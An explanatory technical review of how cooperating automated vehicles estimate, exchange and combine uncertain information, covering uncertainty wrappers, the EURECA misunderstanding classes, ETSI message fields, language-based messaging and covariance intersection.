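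The researchers tested five smoother methods. They used a driving simulator to create images of pedestrians up to 25 metres away in many kinds of weather, and ran an existing detector on them. They built the trees with about 1.2 million cases, calibrated them with 400,000 and tested them with another 400,000. The detector was wrong in about 28 per cent of cases.

A *random forest* averages the estimates of many trees. *Fuzzy* and *soft* trees place a case partly in several groups and average the groups' estimates, so a pedestrian near the boundary between two groups gets a value between theirs.

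The main measure was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome, which is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the wrapper outputs a 20 per cent probability of error, the squared difference is 0.8² = 0.64 when the output is wrong and 0.2² = 0.04 when it is right. Lower scores are better. *Unreliability* is the part of the score that comes from poor calibration.

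| Method | Brier score | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 0.122 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.123 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Several soft trees combined | 0.163 | 0.163 |

All five alternatives reduced the jumps, though the random forest reduced them least. However, the alternatives' calibration appeared far worse and their estimates were often too low, so Gerber and colleagues concluded that engineers have to trade smoothness against reliability.

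The unreliability figures probably exaggerate this drawback. The measure compares each stated value with the error rate among the cases that received exactly that value. An ordinary tree gives the same value to thousands of cases, but a smooth method gives almost every case its own. A single output is either right or wrong, so a sensible estimate of 30 per cent appears to be off by 30 or 70 percentage points. This would explain why almost the whole Brier score of the soft trees in the table counts as unreliability. A fairer test would group similar values together. The Brier score does not have this problem, and by that measure the random forest was slightly better than the ordinary tree, while the fuzzy and soft methods were worse.

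### Several images of the same sign

A car approaching a traffic sign takes many images of it and can combine the model's outputs by voting. Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested this in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), using 1,307 series of images from a German collection, each showing the approach to one sign. They added rain, haze, dirt, motion blur and five other disturbances, in combinations based on German weather records and street locations.

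With ten images per series, single outputs were wrong in 7.89 per cent of cases. A majority vote over all images so far in the series reduced the error rate to 5.57 per cent on average, and to 3.69 per cent at the tenth image.

The uncertainty of the vote is harder to calculate. If three images each have an error probability of 10 per cent, multiplying the values gives 0.1 per cent. But this is valid only if the errors are independent, which they are not when mud on the sign affects every image. Using the lowest of the three values favours estimates that are too low by chance, while using the highest is usually too cautious.

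Groß and colleagues instead gave the decision tree four more quality factors: the share of images that agree with the vote, the number of images so far, the number of different labels among them, and the sum of the certainties of the agreeing images. In the table, *overconfidence* is the part of the Brier score due to uncertainty estimates that are too low.

| Estimate for the vote | Brier score | Overconfidence |
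|---|---|---|
| Value for the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| All values multiplied | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest value | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Highest value | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Wrapper with the new factors | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

Multiplication has by far the highest overconfidence, which matters more for safety than its Brier score, which looks acceptable. The new wrapper did best on both measures. Two factors, the share of agreeing images and the sum of their certainties, were enough to reach its Brier score. For 65.9 per cent of cases, the new wrapper put an upper limit of 0.72 per cent on the uncertainty, at 99.9 per cent confidence. The ordinary wrapper's lowest limit was more than twice as high and applied to about half as many cases.

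### Use beyond traffic signs

Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes an industry project in which the institute, where the wrapper was developed, applied it to an existing component at IAV, an automotive engineering company. The page gives no error rates, so the project shows that industry is interested in the wrapper but not how well the limits held in practice. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* presents a 30-month project with industry and research partners that contributes to ISO/IEC TS 25223, a planned international specification on uncertainty in AI systems.

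Some researchers use the name "uncertainty wrapper" for a different method. *Dirichlet uncertainty wrappers for actionable algorithm accuracy accountability and auditability* (2019) also treats the model as a black box, but it estimates only aleatory uncertainty and has no scope check.

In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested the wrapper with small neural networks that identify types of blood cell from laser measurements rather than images. The wrapper estimated the uncertainty for each cell, and the researchers added up these values to get a range for each cell type's share of a blood sample.

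The ranges were usually wider when a network's result was far from the true share, so they could warn a doctor to check the sample. For one donor, the warning drew attention to a mistake in the labels experts had assigned by hand. Such mistakes also affect calibration, because a wrapper counts a correct output as an error if the label is wrong.

### Many images, few signs

For another donor, the network was wrong and the range was too narrow to contain the true share. Jöckel and colleagues suggest that the range may have been too narrow because the calculation treats all cells as independent. The calibration data contained about 2.3 million cells from only 33 people. If one person's cells are unusual, the network may misclassify thousands of them in the same way.

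The study of image series has a similar problem. Its calibration data contained about 110,000 images, but these came from only 392 original series. The researchers used each series 28 times with different disturbances and took ten images each time. In the extreme case, the model would be right or wrong about all images of a series together, leaving only 392 independent cases. Even without a single error, the upper limit would then be 1.7 per cent, more than twice the stated 0.72 per cent.

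The true figure probably lies between these extremes, because the weather varied between copies of the same series. The overconfidence of 0.0 is also reassuring, since Groß and colleagues measured it on series they had not used for calibration, although those series came from the same collection and had the same kinds of artificial disturbance. Engineers who want a safer limit can calibrate with one randomly chosen image per sign, but they would need many more signs.

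### Conditions that the groups leave out

An upper limit on the error rate applies only to the mixture of conditions in the calibration data. Suppose a group called "rain" contains 80 per cent light rain, in which the reader is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent heavy rain, in which it is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The group's average error rate is 1.8 per cent. A car that joins a platoon in heavy rain will get a limit based on this average, although the reader is wrong almost three times as often in those conditions. More calibration data with the same mixture would only make the estimate of 1.8 per cent more precise.

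Artificial disturbances may also be unrealistic. Groß and colleagues matched how often each kind of weather occurs in Germany, but they had to simulate its effect on the image. In outdoor tests by Smith and colleagues, sensor performance also depended on water on the sensor windows and on the targets. If the simulation leaves out such effects, the calibration undercounts errors.

Splitting the rain group helps only if the car can measure how hard it is raining. Many cars have a rain sensor, but they may not have one for a dirty lens or a faded sign. A second learned component can estimate such conditions from the image, but it can also be wrong. The weather estimators tested by Taylor and colleagues were often wrong in fog.

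Errors in measuring a quality factor do little harm if engineers calibrate with the same sensors that the car will use. The groups are then based on the sensors' readings, and the error counts already include cases in which those readings were wrong. Calibration in a simulator can lack this advantage. In the pedestrian study, the trees could use each pedestrian's exact distance and type because the simulator recorded them. A real car would have to estimate these values, and it might have nothing to estimate them from if its detector missed the pedestrian.

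Even with perfect sensors, the wrapper gives every image in a group the same limit. If no quality factor describes whether a branch covers the sign, it may give 0.2 per cent on a dry day both for a clearly visible sign and for one half hidden by a branch. The model's own score may be lower for the half-hidden sign, so it can contain information that the wrapper lacks.

Engineers can combine the two by using information from the model as a quality factor. Jöckel and colleagues did this in a simple form in the blood study, where one of the tree's inputs was whether the network had identified a cell as the type in question. For natural killer cells, a type of immune cell, this lowered the Brier score from 0.0051 to 0.0049. A further factor, based on how many similar cells in the same sample had received the same label, helped lower it to 0.0043. The extra factors brought no improvement for B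 and T cells, which the networks already identified very reliably.

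## How do systems misunderstand each other's messages?

An uncertainty wrapper covers mistakes in the joining car's own perception. It does not help when a partner's message arrives intact but uses concepts the receiver lacks, as with the electric car's goal of reaching a charging station. Hildebrandt, Bandyszak and colleagues (2019) designed *EURECA*, an "epistemic uncertainty classification scheme for runtime information exchange", so that engineers can find such misunderstandings while they are still writing a system's requirements.

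### What a formal vocabulary contains

Before two machines can exchange goals, each needs a list of the things a message can refer to and the ways those things can be related. The leader's list might contain the goal "MinimizeEnergyConsumption" and the relation "hasSupportingGoal", which must link one goal to another. Computer scientists call such a list a TBox, from "terminological". Software can check a message against the TBox, and the check would fail if the sender had used "hasSupportingGoal" to link a goal to a temperature.

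EURECA has four classes for mismatched vocabularies (T1 to T4, for "type") and four for the content of a particular message (I1 to I4, for "instance"). In the running example, the platoon leader has a combustion engine and an electric car is trying to join. Böhm and colleagues give an example for each class but few remedies, so an engineer has to work out what the leader's software can still do with the message.

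### Different vocabularies

In a *known difference in scope* (T1), a relation familiar to the receiver connects an unfamiliar concept to a familiar one. The electric car sends the goal "MinimizeEnergyConsumption" with the supporting goal "IncreaseDownhillRecuperation". Recuperation means charging the battery by braking with the motor, and the leader's vocabulary has no entry for it. The leader can infer that the unknown item is a goal that helps save energy. It cannot infer that the goal involves braking on descents, which matters to the vehicle behind. One remedy is for the leader to ask for the car's expected deceleration, a quantity in both vocabularies.

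In an *unknown difference in scope* (T2), the connecting relation is unfamiliar too. The car sends "DesiredStateAtDestination", linked by "hasStateOfCharge" to "StateOfCharge". The leader recognises only "DesiredStateAtDestination", so it can infer that the car has some requirement for its arrival, but not whether this concerns the battery, the time or the parking space. The leader could ask the car to restate the requirement in shared terms, such as a maximum speed. If the car cannot, the leader should at least report that it is ignoring the requirement, so that the car can decide whether to join anyway.

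With a *distinct scope* (T3), the unknown concept, such as "ReachNextChargingStation", has no connection to the leader's vocabulary. Böhm and colleagues consider repair during operation barely possible in this case. The leader can infer only that it has received something it cannot interpret. If it reports this, the car may be able to send the charging station's coordinates as an ordinary destination.

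An *inconsistent ontological commitment* (T4) means that both vehicles represent the concept but define or measure it differently. The electric car reports its consumption in kilowatt-hours, while the leader uses litres. Converting between them can mislead. A litre of petrol contains about 9 kilowatt-hours, so 18 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres becomes 2 litres. No ordinary petrol car uses so little, so the leader might reject the figure as a fault. If the message leaves out the unit, the leader may read the number as 18 litres.

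Mismatched definitions of length can be more dangerous. Suppose the follower reports a 20-metre gap measured between the centres of two cars, each 4.5 metres long, while the joining car treats the figure as the distance between bumpers. The free space is only 15.5 metres. Both vehicles use metres and the label "gap", so an automatic check finds nothing wrong. They need a shared definition, set before the drive, of where the measurement starts and ends.

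### Content that does not fit

*Semantically inconsistent information* (I1) is a value used where the vocabulary does not allow it. The car attaches "MaximumPowerConsumption" to its goal of saving energy. The leader's vocabulary includes this concept for its own power outlet, but allows only "MaximumFuelConsumption" for this goal. The leader can keep the goal, discard the value and request one of a permitted kind.

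*Situationally incomplete information* (I2) lacks something the receiver needs at that moment. The leader needs a maximum fuel consumption to assess the request, but the car sends only its destination. The leader can check whether the routes match and ask for the missing value, but the car is electric and has no fuel consumption to report. The leader therefore needs either a rule for assessing requests without this value or a safe way to refuse them.

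*Situationally inconsistent information* (I3) contradicts what the receiver expects. For example, the leader expects every vehicle's range to fall over time, but when the platoon drives down a steep road, the electric car recharges its battery by braking and reports a longer range. The leader can infer that either the report or its own expectation is wrong. In this case, the report is correct. Comparing it with the slope of the road and the type of vehicle would be better than discarding it.

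*Missing type membership* (I4) occurs when information arrives without a label. For example, the leader receives geographical coordinates but cannot tell whether they are the car's position, its destination or the site of an accident. If the leader's radar detects a car at that spot, the coordinates are more likely to be the car's position. Asking the sender is safer if there is time.

### Filling in the table

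Engineers use EURECA by building a table. According to Törsleff, Hildebrandt and colleagues, in *Identifying Epistemic Uncertainties in Collaborative System Groups*, the first column names a vocabulary of the system under design, such as its goals, and the second lists the elements that may cause a misunderstanding. The other columns stand for the eight classes, and a checkmark records each problem the analysis finds. Böhm and colleagues recommend entering the communication scenario instead of a checkmark, because engineers can then see which entries to revise when a scenario changes. Part of a table for the leader, condensed to one column for the class, could look like this:

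| Element of the goal vocabulary | Class | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| ReachNextChargingStation | T3 | Car asks to join |
| hasConsumption | T4 | Car reports its consumption |
| MaximumFuelConsumption | I2 | Car asks to join |
| Range | I3 | Platoon drives downhill |

The table is meant to describe the leader's vocabulary, but it includes the charging-station entry because the leader's vocabulary lacks that concept. Engineers at a combustion-car maker can add the entry only if they already have electric partners in mind. Like the other design-stage models, EURECA can therefore miss differences that engineers do not anticipate.

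Böhm and colleagues evaluated the scheme only for the automotive domain. They are confident that it also suits distributed energy production and adaptive factories, because the classes come from an analysis of how formal vocabularies represent knowledge, not from anything particular to cars. That is a good reason to expect the same kinds of misunderstanding in a factory, but EURECA, like the orthogonal model, still needs a study comparing engineers who use it with engineers who don't.

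### Agreeing on the fields in advance

Carmakers can avoid many of these problems by using one vocabulary from the start. ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, maintains a data dictionary that defines fields for messages between vehicles. Vehicles broadcast their own position and movement in *cooperative awareness messages*, currently specified in ETSI's *Cooperative Awareness Service* (2026). They use *collective perception messages*, defined in ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023), to describe objects that their sensors have detected.

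The dictionary gives each field a fixed unit and reserves certain numbers for special cases:

| Field | Meaning of the number | Reserved values |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Steps of 0.1 m/s² | 161: unavailable |
| Accuracy of the acceleration | Steps of 0.1 m/s², at 95% confidence | 101: worse than 10 m/s²; 102: unavailable |
| Accuracy of the altitude | Code for a range at 95% confidence, e.g. 6 for 0.5 to 1 m | 14: worse than 200 m; 15: unavailable |
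| Time stamp | Milliseconds since the start of 2004 | None |

For horizontal position, the sender describes an ellipse that should contain the true position 95 per cent of the time. ETSI defines the ellipse by half the length of each axis and the direction of the longer axis relative to north.

If a reserved value marks the accuracy as out of range, the receiver must not trust the measurement, but if it marks the accuracy as unavailable, the measurement may still be good. For the steering-wheel angle, the dictionary notes that accuracy may be unavailable because a cheap sensor cannot calculate it or because the vehicle's internal network has a fault. A receiver that treated both reserved values alike would either discard usable data or rely on invalid data.

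Collective perception messages can also express uncertainty about an object's type. A sender may report "passenger car" with 60 per cent confidence and "light truck" with 30, as long as the total does not exceed 100. The data for each object includes the time it was measured, and each position or speed value must be sent with its accuracy at 95 per cent confidence.

Fixed units remove most cases of T4. A fixed list of fields prevents senders from using concepts that receivers lack, but it also limits vehicles to exchanging what the list contains. A field definition published for ROS, a widely used collection of robot software, lists seven types of energy storage, including electric, diesel and gasoline, so the leader could recognise the joining car as electric. But awareness and perception messages describe the current state of traffic, and neither has a field for the goal of reaching a charging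 station.

A valid message can also be incomplete. An object's class, size and age are all optional, so a message may report an object in the gap without indicating whether it is a motorcycle or a cardboard box. The joining car can at least stay out of the gap until it has more information.

### Where a standard leaves room for error

A shared dictionary can contain mistakes. In version 2.1.1 of ETSI's dictionary, the entry for the steering-wheel angle uses steps of 1.5 degrees for turns to the right but 0.1 degrees for most turns to the left. The 0.1 is almost certainly an error, since the entry gives 1.5 degrees as its unit and sets the limit on the left at 765 degrees, which is 510 steps of 1.5. A car whose steering wheel is turned 30 degrees to the left should send the number 20, but software that follows the entry literally would read this as 2 degrees.

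Two standards can also conflict. The dictionary defines shapes on a grid that points east and north, but the perception specification overrides this for the area that a vehicle's sensor covers, which it describes relative to the vehicle. Detected objects in the same message still use the east–north grid. If a car driving north reports that its sensor covers an area 50 metres ahead, a receiver that also used the grid for this area would place it 50 metres to the east.

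Message time stamps count every elapsed millisecond, whereas ordinary clock time occasionally inserts a leap second. By 2022 the two differed by five seconds. A receiver that did not correct for the difference would misjudge the age of every message by five seconds. In that time, a car moving at 25 metres per second travels 125 metres.

New editions bring back differences in scope. Version 2.1.1 added "animal" to the list of station types, with the number 13, to cover cases such as a transmitter carried by a horse. An older receiver can identify 13 as a station type but not which type, which is a T1 problem. ETSI published a later edition, *Applications and facilities layer common data dictionary*, in October 2023, and vehicles built to different editions will share the road for many years.

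Some fields also have a standard format but not a fully standard meaning. The optional "object perception quality" runs from 0 to 15 and combines three ratings: how long the sender has tracked the object, how consistently it has detected it, and how confident its detection system is. Suppose these ratings are 8, 12 and 13. With equal weights, the overall quality is 11. ETSI leaves the calculation of detection confidence to each system, so another manufacturer's software might rate confidence at 9 instead of 13 for the same object, which lowers the overall quality to 9 when rounded down. A receiver that accepts only objects rated 10 or higher would keep the first report and discard the second, although the evidence for the object is the same.

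### When the stated accuracy is wrong

An accuracy field is only as reliable as the sender's estimate of its own errors. Suppose the joining car's radar measures a distance with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and a partner reports the same distance with a stated accuracy of 0.5 metres at 95 per cent confidence. If the partner's errors are normally distributed, its stated accuracy corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.26 metres. Inverse-variance weighting then gives the partner's value 79 per cent of the weight, and the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.23 metres.

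If the partner's true accuracy is 2 metres, the real standard deviation of the result is 0.82 metres, which is worse than the radar alone. The reported 95 per cent range then contains the true distance only about 41 per cent of the time.

Engineers acting in good faith can cause such errors if they understand "accuracy" differently. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an association founded by vehicle manufacturers, warns in its *Technical Report on CPM Object Quality* (2021) that people use the same terms for different concepts. The report therefore defines *precision* as the absence of random scatter, *trueness* as the absence of bias, and *accuracy* as both together. A covariance matrix measures only precision, so a sender that calculates its accuracy from the covariance alone leaves out any bias. A few pages later, however, the report contradicts its own definitions by describing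 the covariance matrix as giving the accuracy of a measurement.

Aviation uses separate codes for typical errors and for rare large ones. Aircraft broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), together with codes for its quality. Section 91.227 of the US federal aviation regulations sets minimum levels for use in much of US airspace:

| Code | What it states | Examples | US minimum |
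|---|---|---|---|
| NACp (accuracy) | Radius that contains the true position 95% of the time | 8: under 93 m; 10: under 10 m | 8 |
| NIC (integrity) | Much safer outer radius | 7: under 370 m; 8: under 185 m | 7 |
| SIL (integrity level) | Chance that the true position is outside the outer radius without a warning | 2: up to 1 in 100,000; 3: up to 1 in 10 million | 3 |

The 95 per cent figure in European vehicle messages has no such outer limit. Even if the sender's figure is perfectly calibrated, the position error exceeds it in one message out of 20, or once every two seconds on average at ten messages a second, and the accuracy field does not indicate by how much. For a car about to enter a gap, a rare error of 10 metres matters more than a typical error of half a metre. But the integrity codes also come from the sender's own equipment, so a fault that corrupts both the position and its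 codes can go unnoticed.

A receiver can test a partner's stated accuracy if it can observe the same thing itself. The joining car could compare the broadcast position of the vehicle ahead with its own radar readings and give the broadcasts less weight if the two differ by more than the stated accuracies allow. The car cannot make this comparison for objects that only the partner can detect, and it needs the partner's help most with those objects.

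### Messages in ordinary language

*UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which vehicles exchange sentences. Every vehicle first broadcasts its position and velocity, then contacts only nearby vehicles heading towards its own destination. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, plans the next manoeuvre. A typical message is "pedestrian entering crosswalk at 3 m, speed 1.2 m/s". The sender adds a calibrated confidence for each detected object, and the receiver favours messages that reduce its own uncertainty.

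In simulated traffic, UNCAP reduced the amount of transmitted data by 63 per cent and raised a driving score by 31 per cent. The paper's abstract also gives a fourfold increase in the distance margin during near misses, but the introduction gives a fourfold reduction. A human reader can guess that the abstract is right because a smaller margin would not be an improvement, but a vehicle that receives one short sentence may have no second passage to check it against.

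Communicating in ordinary language largely avoids the three classes of missing concepts. A language model in the combustion-engine leader could easily interpret "I want to reach the next charging station", even if the leader's manufacturer had never considered electric cars. It could also ask for missing information or explain what a set of coordinates refers to. However, the leader's planning software still needs a way to act on this information. If the software can only compare destinations and speeds, the model has to translate the charging station into those terms.

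Inconsistent definitions (T4) become a worse problem. In the message about the pedestrian, "at 3 m" could mean three metres from the sender, from the kerb or from the receiver's lane. Another example from Bhatt and colleagues, "changing lane left in 2 s", could mean that the manoeuvre will begin or end in two seconds, counted from when the sender wrote the sentence or when the receiver got it. ETSI's fields avoid such ambiguity by including a reference point and a time stamp. Missing types (I4) can also return if a sentence contains a number without making clear what it measures.

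Language models also introduce a kind of error that EURECA does not classify separately. When a conventional receiver meets an unknown concept, the look-up fails and the software can react. A language model will usually produce some interpretation even when it has misread the sentence, so a failure that would have been obvious can go unnoticed. Bhatt and colleagues criticise an earlier system, LangCoop, as vulnerable to such misinterpretations. UNCAP's confidence figures estimate whether the sender identified an object correctly, not whether the receiver understood the message. UNCAP also attaches an uncertainty score to the final driving decision, but a model that has misread a message may still assign low uncertainty to its decision.

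In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 400 publications and found that language makes vehicles' intentions and plans easier to inspect. The evidence still comes mostly from simulations, and they regard delay, reliability and safety as open problems. For a platoon, combining fixed fields with ordinary language seems more sensible than using sentences alone. The fixed fields would carry positions, times and the go-ahead to change lanes, and sentences would carry goals that the standard does not cover. A misread sentence about a charging station might then cause a detour, but the data the car needs to enter the gap would still have defined units and reference points.

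## How should estimates from several systems be combined?

Suppose car A detects a stopped vehicle and sends the vehicle's estimated position to cars B and C. B cannot see the vehicle but forwards A's estimate to C. C now has two messages based on the same observation. If C's software treats them as independent, it assigns the estimate higher confidence without any new evidence, which engineers call *double counting*.

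Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, works through the simplest case. Two estimates each have a variance of 1, so inverse-variance weighting gives the combination a variance of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. But if one is a copy of the other, the true variance is still 1. The error grows with repetition. Vehicles send messages ten times a second, and if C counted ten copies of A's estimate as separate observations, it would calculate a variance of 0.1.

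Partly related errors are more common than exact copies. If two estimates each have a variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is (1 + *ρ*)/2. This is 0.5 for unrelated errors, 0.75 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1 for copies. Software that assumes independence calculates 0.5 in all three cases.

### Where related errors come from

Relaying is only one cause of correlated errors. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) also lists sensors that interfere with each other and a shared model of how objects move. For example, two cars that have never communicated may both predict that a van will keep its speed. If the van brakes, both predictions place it too far ahead by the same distance.

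In a simulation by Forsling and colleagues, a car and a truck track a van approaching a junction and exchange their estimates. When the software ignored the correlations between these estimates, it calculated an uncertainty so small that it gave new measurements too little weight, and the estimated path overshot the van's turn. This is a single simulated case, although the researchers consider it typical.

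Cars can avoid relayed copies by sending only what they have worked out themselves. In Abdel Madjid, Mebrahtu and colleagues (2026), *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion*, cars broadcast only those forecasts of where other road users will go that include no information from a partner. However, the combining step treats the errors of different cars as independent, so a shared wrong assumption about braking would count twice. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests exchanging residuals, the differences between readings and predictions, because their errors are less closely related than those of complete estimates.

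Engineers also cannot safely guess the correlation and put it into the formula, because even the highest possible value is unsafe. If two estimates have variances of 1 and 4 and the assumed correlation is 1, the second error would always be twice the first. The software could then subtract the second estimate from twice the first and report a variance of zero.

### Covariance intersection

Covariance intersection is a rule for combining estimates whose errors may be related in any way. For estimates *a* and *b* with covariance matrices *A* and *B*, it calculates

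*P*⁻¹ = *ωA*⁻¹ + (1 − *ω*)*B*⁻¹

*x* = *P*(*ωA*⁻¹*a* + (1 − *ω*)*B*⁻¹*b*)

where *x* is the combined estimate, *P* is its stated covariance, and *ω* is a number between 0 and 1. The software usually picks the *ω* that makes *P* smallest, for example by the sum of its variances. Without the factors *ω* and 1 − *ω*, this would be ordinary inverse-variance weighting. Because the factors add up to 1, information that both estimates contain counts only once. For two copies with a variance of 1, the result is 1.

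The proof is short for *ω* = ½. The rule then amounts to doubling both variances and combining the estimates as if they were independent. Let *u* and *v* be the two errors after weighting, so that the combined error is *u* + *v*. For any two numbers,

(*u* + *v*)² + (*u* − *v*)² = 2*u*² + 2*v*²

Since (*u* − *v*)² is never negative, the average of (*u* + *v*)² cannot exceed the average of 2*u*² + 2*v*², which is the rule's stated variance. This argument does not use the correlation. Similar reasoning covers other values of *ω* and estimates with several dimensions.

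Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, proved that no rule can guarantee a smaller covariance than covariance intersection when combining two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, covariance intersection is not necessarily the best rule.

Covariance intersection's guarantee holds only if neither input understates its own uncertainty. *Arithmetic Average Density Fusion* (2021) warns that if one input is overconfident, the result very likely will be too. The effect can be severe for a single quantity such as distance, because covariance intersection then keeps only the estimate with the smaller stated variance. Suppose the joining car's radar has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and a partner states 0.26 metres when its true standard deviation is 1.02 metres. Covariance intersection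 would discard the radar's estimate and adopt the partner's. Inverse-variance weighting would also do worse than the radar alone, but its true standard deviation would be about 0.8 metres.

### What the caution costs

Suppose car A measures an object's position well along the road and car B measures it well across the road. The covariance matrices of their estimates are diag(1, 4) and diag(4, 1), in square metres.

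| Estimate | Variance along the road | Variance across the road |
|---|---|---|
| Car A alone | 1 | 4 |
| Car B alone | 4 | 1 |
| Combined as if independent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Covariance intersection, *ω* = ½ | 1.6 | 1.6 |

If the errors are independent, each combined variance is 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8. Covariance intersection gives 1/(½ × 1 + ½ × ¼) = 1.6 for each. The sum of the two variances still falls from 5 to 3.2, so the exchange is worthwhile. But a car that needs only the distance along the road should keep A's estimate, which has a variance of 1 in that direction.

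With equal weights, both methods produce the same position and differ only in the uncertainty they report. If the errors are independent, covariance intersection gives twice the true variance. A car that keeps a margin of two standard deviations would then leave 2.5 metres instead of 1.8 and might not enter a gap that was large enough. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the rule treats all data as fully correlated and cannot benefit from independent information. Forsling and colleagues add that repeated use over time can make the covariance unnecessarily large.

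Engineers can recover some of the lost precision if they know that part of each estimate's error is independent, such as the noise of each car's own radar. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that applies the cautious rule only to the rest of the error. Suppose two estimates each have a variance of 1, half of it from independent noise. Averaging them halves the independent part to 0.25, but the other 0.5 may not shrink at all, so the safe figure is 0.75. Plain covariance intersection gives 1, and assuming full independence gives 0.5. The method works only if the sender reports the two parts separately and has divided them correctly.

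### Combining yes-or-no detections

A report that a gap is "free" or "occupied" has no covariance. Software can combine such reports with Bayes' rule, which updates the odds that the gap is occupied:

new odds = old odds × P(report if occupied) / P(report if free)

Suppose 10 per cent of gaps are occupied, so the odds that a gap is occupied start at 1 to 9. A car reports "occupied" for 90 per cent of occupied gaps and 5 per cent of free ones. One such report multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.05 = 18, which makes them 2 to 1, or a probability of 67 per cent. A report of "free" multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105.

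Multiplying the factors of two reports assumes that the cars make their mistakes independently. The table compares this case with the opposite extreme, in which the second car always gives the same answer as the first.

| Reports | Probability of "occupied" if mistakes are independent | If the second car always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Both "occupied" | 97% | 67% |
| One of each | 17% | Cannot happen |
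| Both "free" | 0.12% | 1.2% |

The last row matters most for a joining car, because software that wrongly assumes independence underestimates the chance of an occupied gap by a factor of ten.

### Taking the higher confidence

UNCAP, Bhatt and colleagues' system in which cars exchange sentences, instead keeps the higher of the two calibrated confidences when two cars detect the same object. Confidences of 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.7, whereas Bayes' rule with even starting odds and independent errors would give 0.78. UNCAP's rule cannot count the same evidence twice, because adding a copy of the 0.7 estimate leaves the result at 0.7.

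The weakness of this rule is that a partner can never lower a car's confidence. If one car gives an object a 90 per cent chance of being a shadow and an equally reliable car gives it 10 per cent, the evidence is balanced, but the rule returns 90 per cent. Bhatt and colleagues write that the combined perception is never worse than the best observer's, but this holds only if the most confident car is also the most accurate.

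UNCAP also excludes information that doesn't raise the car's confidence in its plan. Applied literally, this rule would filter out a warning that a motorcycle is in the gap the car plans to move into. In the simulations, cars did stop or delay a merge after warnings from partners, so the filter evidently lets some warnings through. Designers of a safety-critical version would still need to ensure that it never blocks them.

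In the published comparison, combining detections improved the driving score. The score was 48.9 per cent without communication and 52.4 per cent when cars broadcast everything but did not fuse the detections. Fusing them by taking the maximum raised it to 78.8 per cent. Choosing partners selectively added only 1.5 points more but cut the data sent from 89 to 33 kilobytes. The comparison did not include Bayes' rule or covariance intersection, so it does not show that taking the maximum is the best way to combine detections.

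Average confidence in the detected objects rose from 0.25 to 0.71. This is weaker evidence than the driving scores, because a rule that always keeps the higher confidence value can only raise the average, whether or not the detections are correct.

### Two cars with the same model

Two cars from one manufacturer may run the same trained model. If its training data contained few motorcycles at night, both cars are likely to miss the same motorcycle, so their agreement that a gap is free is weak evidence.

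Different software makes systems less likely to fail together but does not rule it out. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that even separately designed versions of a program tend to fail together, a result that experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others have replicated. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) concludes from preliminary results that engineers cannot assume neural networks fail independently, even when the networks use different sources of data. Those results do not directly cover sensors as different as camera and radar.

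Two cars that run the same model still view an object from different angles, and low sun may blind only one of them. Their agreement therefore provides some evidence, and engineers can measure how much. Suppose they test both cars on 1,000 occupied gaps, and each car wrongly reports 100 of them as free. If the errors were independent, the cars would share about 10 of them. If they share 50, two reports of "free" leave a probability of about 0.6 per cent that the gap is occupied, five times the probability with independent errors.

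This test has to compare the two cars' errors on the same objects at the same time. Graf shows that separate error statistics for each source cannot replace this comparison. In one of his examples, some components of two sources' errors have a correlation of 0.9, even though the sources' largest errors point in perpendicular directions.

### When reports contradict each other

A receiver must first establish that two reports concern the same object at the same moment. In the system of Abdel Madjid and colleagues, the receiving car discards the part of a partner's forecast that already lies in the past, shifts the rest to its own timeline, and then matches objects by position. A missing match does not by itself mean that the reports conflict, because a partner may see something that the car cannot. The car can add such an object to its map as known only from others.

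For matched objects, the receiver can compare the difference with the stated uncertainties. Bochardt and Uhlmann (2010), in *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing Ellipsoid*, describe the usual measure, the squared Mahalanobis distance. For a single quantity, it is the same ratio as in the residual check of a Kalman filter:

*d*² = (*a* − *b*)² / (*A* + *B*)

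Suppose the joining car places a vehicle at 20 metres and the leader places it at 23 metres, each with a variance of 0.25. Then *d*² = 9/0.5 = 18. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, chance alone produces a value this large only about once in 45,000 comparisons. With variances of 4, *d*² would be 1.1, and a three-metre difference would be unremarkable. No formula separates a fault from a rare random error, so engineers have to choose the limit for *d*² themselves.

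The test can miss errors in two ways. A report with a very large stated uncertainty will rarely fail it, although that report will also carry little weight. The test also misses an error that two cars share, because their estimates agree and *d*² is close to zero.

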